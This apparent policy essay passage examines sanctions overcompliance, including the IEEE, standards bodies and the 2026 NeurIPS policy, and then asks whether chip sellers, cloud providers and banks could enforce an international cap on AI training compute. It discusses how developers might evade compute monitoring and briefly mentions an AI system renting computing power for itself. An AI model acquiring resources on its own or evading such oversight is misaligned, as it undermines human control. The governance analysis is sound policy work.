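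Other research offers only indirect evidence. The earlier survey of 610 firms linked pressure to overcompliance, but it concerned Russia and Belarus. Crosignani and colleagues cite a contrasting study by Besedeš and others, which found that financial sanctions did little collateral damage to German companies. They suggest that sanctions usually hit small countries or a few minor targets, whereas China is a major market. They also cite Han, Jiang and Mei, who found that American export controls encouraged Chinese firms to innovate in ways that reduced their dependence on American technology. Neither of these two studies tests why suppliers drop customers that are on no list.

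Overcompliance probably explains some of the ended relationships, because suppliers' behaviour towards unlisted customers changed much more than the legal risk of supplying them did. The 45–75% figure is an upper bound on the share due to overcompliance, and the true share could be well below it.

### Huawei and the peer reviewers

The export rules exempt published work and open basic research, so research should be easier to protect than trade. But scientific work passes through closed stages before publication, and American organisations run many of them.

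The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional society that publishes many leading journals in computing and electronics, has run into this problem under both sanctions and export controls. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The reversal let IEEE journals keep reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

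After Huawei's listing in May 2019, the IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing or editing papers, though they could still submit their own. The society was concerned that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei engineer might count as an export to Huawei if the manuscript contained technology that the export rules covered.

Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the rules required. The department answered that the rules did not restrict peer review, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written for AI researchers. The IEEE lifted the restriction at the start of June, within days after it became public.

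### Silence in the standards meetings

The same listing caused a longer-lasting problem in the bodies that write technical standards, such as those for 5G mobile networks. Companies send engineers to these bodies' meetings to propose designs and argue over drafts. Huawei was one of the most active participants. Many meetings were open only to members, so what an American engineer said there might not count as published, and explaining a design with someone from Huawei present could be an unlicensed export.

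Some American companies responded by telling their engineers to say less in standards meetings or stay away. It is hard to measure how many did, because an engineer who keeps quiet still appears on the attendance list. This worked against the purpose of the blacklist, because Huawei kept attending and, with fewer American engineers arguing against it, had more chance to get its own designs into the standards.

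BIS published an advisory opinion in August 2019, but companies remained unsure. In June 2020 it issued a rule that let them share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop a standard. The rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so American engineers in working groups with other Entity List firms had the same doubts as before. In September 2022, BIS extended the permission to everyone on the Entity List and added software and some encryption technology.

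Standards work is only partly a case of overcompliance, because some of the sharing may have needed a licence. American companies were obeying a restriction that was broader than the government wanted, and BIS had to change the rules. The IEEE, by contrast, had worried about something the rules already allowed, and a reply from the Commerce Department was enough to settle the matter.

### Which lists the NeurIPS policy covered

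A foundation registered in California runs NeurIPS, one of the most important AI research conferences. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that said American law prohibited it from providing services to people "representing sanctioned institutions". NeurIPS counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, so it would not accept papers from these institutions.

Reports disagree about whom the policy excluded. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* says the handbook linked to a database that included the Entity List. Yicai Global (2026) also describes the excluded institutions as being on the "entity list". But another Yicai Global article, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, says the policy covered the SDN List, which it says includes about 873 Chinese entities.

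The link settles most of the question. Both The Transmitter and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* report that it led to OFAC's Sanctions List Search. OFAC describes this tool as covering the SDN List and a group of its other lists, including one of Chinese military companies. The Entity List is not among them:

| List | Did the linked tool search it? | What the law restricts | Barred after the correction? |
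|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Yes | Almost any dealing, including services | Yes |
| OFAC's list of Chinese military companies | Yes | Americans' trading in the companies' securities | No |
| Entity List | No | Unlicensed exports of covered goods and technology | No |

The original policy therefore covered more than the SDN List but, judging by the link, did not cover the Entity List. Huawei and SMIC are on OFAC's military list, which does not restrict reviewing their papers.

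Reporters understandably thought the Entity List was included. Huawei and SMIC are on both lists, and the handbook referred to "trade restrictions" as well as sanctions without defining a sanctioned institution. The "Consolidated Sanctions List" that OFAC's tool searches also has almost the same name as the government's Consolidated Screening List, which does include the Entity List.

The difference mattered most to universities. BIS's three lists included 235 Chinese universities and institutions, according to the New York Fed study, whereas OFAC's military list contains companies. Some of the news coverage would have led a researcher at a university on the Entity List to conclude that NeurIPS had banned them, although a search in the linked tool would not normally have found their employer.

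Whoever wrote the NeurIPS policy treated every match in OFAC's search tool as a ban. NeurIPS could have caught the mistake by reading the search results, because the tool labels matches from lists other than the SDN list "Non-SDN", according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Service*.

### An apology in four days

The China Computer Federation, an academic society, called for a boycott on 25 March. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large government-affiliated body, followed two days later. CAST said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars' travel to NeurIPS and would no longer accept papers from the 2026 conference as representative work in applications to its programmes.

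These bodies had a lot of leverage. Tsinghua University appeared on 390 papers at NeurIPS 2025, more than any other institution or company, WIRED reports. The conference also depends on more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers. Its organisers can accept fewer papers if submissions fall, but they can't easily replace reviewers who refuse to work. At least six scholars publicly turned down posts as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing. Some who protested had no connection to a listed institution. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review because she considered the policy absurd and unfair.

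Later on 27 March, soon after CAST's announcement, NeurIPS reversed the policy, as Baptista reported for Reuters. It apologised and said it had linked to a tool that went beyond its legal obligations because of "miscommunication" with its lawyers. NeurIPS (2026) added that the corrected policy matched its own earlier practice and the policies of the IEEE and other scientific bodies. The timing suggests that the boycott hastened the decision, but researchers outside China had also objected, and the mistake would have been hard to defend once someone checked the law.

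The corrected text, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one. Under it, NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions marked "Non-SDN". The text also places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. That error is harmless, but it suggests that nobody who knew sanctions well checked the final wording. The word "affiliated" could cause more trouble, because it might exclude a researcher whom the law does not restrict but who has a loose connection to an SDN.

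Even the narrower policy may go further than necessary. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has decided whether peer review is a service that sanctions forbid. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that, under narrow conditions, letting sanctioned people speak at certain public conferences was not a prohibited service. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", but this exemption covers finished papers more clearly than the editing that improves them. Until OFAC clarifies whether peer review is allowed, cautious conference organizers will keep refusing SDNs.

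The original policy would have done little for American security. NeurIPS papers are public, so anyone at Huawei can read them. Refusing Huawei's papers would mainly have kept its findings from everyone else at the conference. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told The Transmitter that the policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

### What Chinese researchers did next

Three weeks after the apology, CAST still refused to recognise papers from the conference, The Wire China reported. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair said many of his peers had decided against submitting papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Meanwhile, CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

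That article appeared before the May submission deadline, so it reports intentions rather than a count of lost papers. It also shows why fixing a policy may not undo its effects. NeurIPS could quickly change its own rules but had no control over CAST's, which young researchers in China have to follow if they need CAST's recognition.

Evidence of blacklists' wider effect on research is mixed. Marina Zhang, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that joint AI research by American and Chinese scientists peaked in 2019, the year Huawei was listed. WIRED, however, had earlier found that researchers from the two countries largely kept working together on NeurIPS papers. Visa restrictions and American investigations of scientists with ties to China could also explain much of the decline. One American professor, describing his own caution about contact with Chinese colleagues,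 said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". He was describing a general fear of scrutiny, which reading the lists more accurately would not remove.

### Why some refusals were corrected faster

| Refusal | What ended it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| The IEEE stops Huawei employees from reviewing papers | An answer from the Commerce Department | Days |
| American firms hold back in standards meetings | New BIS rules | 13 months for Huawei, over three years for other listed firms |
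| NeurIPS bars institutions beyond the SDN List | NeurIPS corrects its own policy | Four days |

NeurIPS could act alone because the law had never required the broader ban. The IEEE and the companies in standards bodies wanted an official to confirm that they would not be punished, and the companies had to wait for BIS to write new rules. They got those rules partly because the government did not want to lose influence over 5G.

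All three refusals were also easy to notice. The IEEE and NeurIPS put theirs in writing, so outsiders could compare them with the law, and thousands of researchers objected at once. The companies holding back in standards bodies complained to the government themselves.

A Chinese manufacturer that loses its American supplier has none of these advantages. The supplier may say only that it has changed its sales strategy, or may never answer the first inquiry. The manufacturer has no written policy to challenge and may not know that other customers have had the same experience. The New York Fed study found the pattern only by combining hundreds of suppliers' records, years after many of the refusals. BIS could look for it much sooner by running the same comparison on export declarations after each round of listings. If sales of goods that need no licence fell sharply among unlisted customers,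 BIS could tell exporters which of those sales it considers safe.

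## Could private gatekeepers enforce an international AI agreement?

The gatekeepers described so far mostly enforce lists that one government wrote. Suppose instead that the United States, China and most other countries agreed that no company could use more than 10²⁶ operations to train an AI model without a permit from an international body. The body would list any company that broke this rule, and firms in every member country would have to refuse it chips, computing power, payments and transport.

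A 2023 US executive order used the same number as its threshold for reporting training runs, as Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would reach that threshold in 100 days. The 3,700 servers needed to hold them would cost $1.1 billion at the price in the trading company's order, and would draw about 37 megawatts, not counting cooling. Renting the chips for the 100 days would cost about $140 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour each.

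Refusing companies on the list would be much like the work gatekeepers do now. But someone has to detect a violation before the violator can be listed. That is harder because the agreement forbids an act rather than dealings with particular customers, and gatekeepers can't tell from the name on an order form whether a customer is planning a training run.

### Kraakman's four conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), set out when the law should make gatekeepers responsible for stopping other people's misconduct. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists his four conditions, which in plain terms are:

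1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to stop it are missing or too weak.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

An agreement on training runs meets the first condition only in part. Few companies can afford such a run, and governments know who most of them are, so a regulator could inspect and fine them directly. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than holding the wrongdoers themselves liable. Gatekeeper liability probably fails that test for a developer headquartered in California. Gatekeepers matter more when a developer hides behind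 front companies, operates from a country outside the agreement, or expects its model to be worth more than any fine.

The second condition is easier to meet. A cloud operator that rents out 29,000 chips earns $140 million and, without a legal duty, loses little if the run breaks an agreement. The other two conditions depend on the gatekeeper:

| Gatekeeper | Can it stop a violator that shops around? | Can it detect a violation at reasonable cost? |
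|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or foundry | Yes for new chips, if every country that makes advanced ones takes part; no for chips already sold | Partly, because it knows the first buyer but not always the user |
| Server builder or distributor | Rarely, because there are many resellers | Yes for large orders, which justify a site visit |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Only on its own premises | A cloud provider can measure use exactly, but may not know who is behind an account |
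| Bank | Rarely, because the buyer can use another bank or currency | Only if the payer's name is on a list |
| Carrier | Rarely, because the buyer can hire another forwarder | A forwarder can inspect large consignments; a courier cannot inspect every parcel |

None of them fully meets both conditions. Chip makers and cloud providers come closest, and banks are furthest away.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles, which Zittrain summarises. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. Banks and carriers could act as bouncers against listed violators. Finding violators not yet listed requires a chaperone, and only a cloud provider sees what its customers use hour by hour.

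### Checks by cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud providers identify any customer that rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would collect the company's registration documents, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a statement of how it planned to use the chips. The provider would also check government lists, watch for changes in use and record whom it refused. Because providers bill by the chip-hour, they could calculate a customer's total operations without looking at its code. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent computing power for itself.

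Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of models. They expected training runs to double in size every six to twelve months. At that rate the largest runs would grow between 8 and 64 times in three years, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many ordinary developers. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer do more with the same chips. Egan and Heim therefore recommended regular reviews. A single government can revise the threshold fairly quickly, but the parties to an international agreement might have to negotiate every revision.

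Providers would also have to report customers that match a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include an internet address in a country of concern, or a senior manager with a current post at a research institution there. A cautious provider could easily mistake this duty to report customers for a duty to refuse them, much as NeurIPS treated every match in OFAC's search tool as a ban.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to refuse service in some cases. They would log all use under a verified identity, report suspicious activity and deny unverified customers any computing power above the threshold. The paper calls customer checks for AI "a natural extension of its success in finance", but nobody has demonstrated that success. Field experiments found that banks respond only weakly to risk and that many company agents ignore the rules.

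Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules by limiting or cutting off access. They note that a provider can measure the size of a training run, but without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot currently tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Providers could therefore help enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a ban on training with certain biological data.

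Governments may not be satisfied with usage figures. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, notes that they could require providers to open and disclose customers' data, despite the providers' encryption and promises of confidentiality. Customers with valuable models would then have a lawful reason to avoid monitored providers. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a customer prove facts about a training run without revealing anything else, but they say it needs more research.

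### Certified countries and registered chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting pressure on governments through an international organisation that certifies countries, not companies, for having adequate AI rules and enforcing them. The organisation would be modelled on FATF and the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping. National regulators would supervise AI companies and data centres. Member countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries.

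A chip exporter could follow this rule easily, because it only has to know whether the destination has a certificate. Compliance would be much harder for an importer. To buy a car part, it might need to know which AI model the supplier's engineers had used, and dropping all suppliers from uncertified countries would be easier. The export ban is also a form of de-risking, since honest companies in an uncertified country would lose access to chips along with the violators. A front company in a certified country would still pass the exporter's check.

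Certification could also require a country to write these trade bans into its own law. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government would have to act to stop it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. However, they warn that if an important country left, others might weaken their own rules or leave too. FATF's record suggests that most countries would pass the necessary laws, but gives less reason to expect that firms would apply them well.

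A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), leaves much less to firms' judgement. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every large cluster of AI chips, move the chips to declared facilities and register them with the treaty's monitoring body. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within a country. Inspectors could visit facilities and transport hubs and examine records.

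Firms would still count, pack and ship the chips, but they could check a document instead of guessing at a customer's purpose. A forwarder would ask whether the shipment had a notice, and a landlord would ask whether the cluster was on the register. The first register is the weak point, because governments would have only 120 days to find chips whose owners may want to hide them.

### Audits of AI developers

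Other proposals involve checking developers directly. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Lifland notes that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors therefore still need chip sellers and cloud providers to account for chips the developer has not declared.

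Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that a basic version of these audits would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, auditors could confirm a large change, such as the paper's example of research on new capabilities falling from 66% of the total to 20%. They could not rule out a hidden training run, because 6% of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

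Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that limits on frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine what the two leading countries could check together to give each more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. Private firms could supply some of the evidence, but Washington is unlikely to trust Alibaba's account of what happens in its data centres, and Beijing is unlikely to trust Microsoft's, so some official verification would have to back up the private checks.

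### Fewer and larger targets

An AI agreement would be easier to enforce than an ordinary blacklist in some ways. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could control most of the new supply. A violator also has to obtain thousands of servers and tens of megawatts of power, which are much harder to hide than a box of components.

The small number of suspects would also make false alarms less of a problem. Suppose 500 customers a year try to buy or rent enough computing power for a run above the limit, and five of them intend to break the agreement. If screening catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about five true alerts and five false ones. At the imaginary bank with a million customers, the same error rates produced one true alert in 210. Even if screening wrongly flagged 10% of the honest customers, investigators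 would have only about 55 cases a year.

Large cloud companies and server builders already employ compliance staff. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost institutions $274 billion worldwide in 2022, but a scheme for AI could be far cheaper. Checking each of the 500 customers at $100,000 apiece would cost $50 million. For a customer paying $140 million in rent, the check would add less than 0.1% to the cost.

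These figures depend on violators asking for everything in one place. Most would have more sense.

### Ways round the gatekeepers

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller sums. A developer could likewise split its rentals among several providers, as Chinese companies could under the November rule. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, but note that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. An agreement could avoid part of this problem by having providers send their records to a public body, and resellers would have to report their customers too.

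Checks on new sales do nothing about chips that a violator already owns. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled. If all of them were H100s, they would be enough for almost five clusters of 29,000, although nobody knows how many belong to the same owner.

A government that owns a data centre can be both customer and gatekeeper, and it may also own the bank that pays for the chips. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI because they expect military agreements to take longer. This limit may be realistic, but it excludes the developers that private companies are least able to refuse.

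Many of the best-placed gatekeepers have a stake in the training runs they would police. Heim and colleagues point out that Google trains AI in its own data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic have close financial ties to cloud companies. They warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A cloud company will readily refuse an unfamiliar customer, but the largest runs are likely to be its own or its partner's. Super Micro's compliance team allegedly had the same problem with a co-founder, but under an AI agreement the whole company could gain from a violation.

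Finally, a government can order its firms not to comply, as China's blocking rules already do for some American sanctions. The United States and China would have less reason to issue such orders if both belonged to the agreement. But if China withdrew, a Chinese cloud provider would obey Beijing and keep serving a developer that the international body had listed. An American provider would be in the same position if Washington withdrew. Private gatekeepers can therefore help enforce an agreement against companies, but not against a major power that has decided to break it, though chip makers elsewhere could make breaking it slower and more expensive.

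### How much extra checks add

Because each gatekeeper misses some violators, an agreement would rely on several. Suppose a chip seller, a bank and a cloud provider each catch 60% of the violators who come to them. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a violator 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 93.6%.

Their mistakes won't be independent if all three buy ownership data from the same vendor. A shell company that fools the vendor then fools everyone. In the table below, each check always catches 60% on its own. What changes is how often the vendor's data are good enough for a check to have any chance of working:

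| Violators that the shared data can expose | Share of those that each check catches | Caught by each check alone | Caught by all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 67% | 60% | 86.7% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 74.4% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the second and third checks add nothing. It would be better if gatekeepers checked different things. The seller could confirm the power supply, the cloud provider could measure use, and customs officials could compare serial numbers. A developer would then have to deceive each of them separately.

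The calculation also applies only if the violator has to deal with all three gatekeepers. A violator that trains on chips it already owns in its own building may deal with none of them.

More checks also mean more refusals. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest customers, and any one flag blocks the deal, 14% of honest customers are refused. Requiring two flags would cut that to 0.7%, but the checks would then catch only 65% of violators. A better rule would be to have an inspector look more closely after one flag, and to decide whether to refuse the deal only after the inspector reports.

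Even with a 93.6% detection rate, a violator who can keep trying under new names may eventually get through. If each attempt has an independent 6.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 48%. Gatekeepers therefore need to know about each other's refusals.

### A shared list with reasons

The international body's list could avoid several of the Entity List's faults. It could give each company's name in the original script, its registration number and its known subsidiaries, and state exactly which transactions firms must refuse. It could also give the reason for each listing, such as "trained a model above the limit in 2027 through this subsidiary." Sellers would then know which affiliates to worry about, and the company would have something specific to challenge. Some evidence would come from intelligence agencies and have to stay secret, but the body could still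 publish a summary.

Members would have to decide how a company gets onto the list. Requiring every government to agree would let a country protect its own developers, but with a simple majority, countries might use the list against commercial rivals.

Refusals could go into a separate, confidential record. Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy in existing export control groups, which prevents a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter after one member has refused it. An AI agreement could apply this policy to large orders, requiring a cloud provider to consult the body before accepting a customer that another provider had turned away. But one provider's mistake would then affect an honest customer's dealings with all the others. Each entry should give the reason for the refusal and expire unless someone confirms it, and the customer should be able to see and contest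 it.

### Safe harbours, test purchases and audits

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* notes that offering gatekeepers immunity may weaken the deterrent effect of existing rules, but that without immunity a new duty may simply be another burden. An AI agreement could protect providers that report a suspicious run promptly and pause it when an official asks. A provider that filed a report but kept hosting the run for payment would not be protected. This would also discourage defensive reports of the kind that banks have an incentive to file in large numbers.

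Inspectors could test gatekeepers by posing as customers, as the researchers who emailed company agents and banks did. If a cloud provider accepts one false customer in five, ten test requests would have an 89% chance of catching it at least once. Some of the test customers should be lawful but unfamiliar, such as a start-up with a small Chinese shareholder, so that inspectors also learn which gatekeepers refuse too many customers. Test purchases would be less useful for billion-dollar orders, because a buyer of that size needs a history that inspectors cannot easily invent. Inspectors could still find out whether a seller asks about the power supply before it quotes a price.

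Heim and colleagues recommend regulating cloud providers themselves through spot checks, a registry of advanced chips and possibly licences, with protection for whistleblowers. Where the provider and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, they want extra outside scrutiny and rules to keep the two sides independent. Auditors could compare the registry with the provider's own records. If the registry listed 100,000 chips but the provider's bills and internal logs accounted for only 70,000, the auditor could ask how the other 30,000 had been used.

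Firms also have to believe they will be penalized for failing an audit. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, though customers also became more evasive.

### Penalties for wrongful refusal

Most gatekeeping rules punish firms only for letting violators through. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, notes that traditional theory concentrates on misconduct and pays little attention to the rights of the people gatekeepers control. *The New Gatekeepers*, which examines laws that make firms inspect and punish other firms, warns that a badly designed system creates a large area of unaccountable authority. A start-up would be subject to such authority if one provider's suspicion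 kept it from renting chips anywhere.

A modest penalty for wrongful refusal could help honest customers without helping violators much. Suppose two companies each offer a cloud provider a margin of $200,000. The provider would pay $50 million for serving a violator, with a 50% chance that officials find out. If it refuses an honest customer, there is a 20% chance that it has to pay that customer $300,000:

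| | Probably honest | Quite possibly a front |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the customer is a front | 1% | 50% |
| Expected penalty for serving it | $250,000 | $12.5 million |
| Expected loss from accepting, after the margin | $50,000 | $12.3 million |
| Expected loss from refusing | $59,400 | $30,000 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

Without the second penalty, refusing would cost nothing and the provider would turn both away.

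A firm should not be penalized for a mistaken refusal if it made the required checks and found an unresolved red flag. The penalty should fall on firms that refuse without checking, or because of a customer's nationality alone. Firms could avoid the penalty by never giving an answer, so the agreement would also need to set a deadline for decisions and require a written reason for each refusal. Heim and colleagues suggest linking enforcement to a process for appeals and corrections.

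A firm that could be penalized both for serving a prohibited customer and for refusing a legitimate one would need a way to resolve hard cases. It could ask the national regulator for a ruling, and the agreement could set a default for when none arrives in time. Under that default, a cloud provider could let the customer start below the limit, since it can cut off access later, but a chip seller should have to wait for the ruling.
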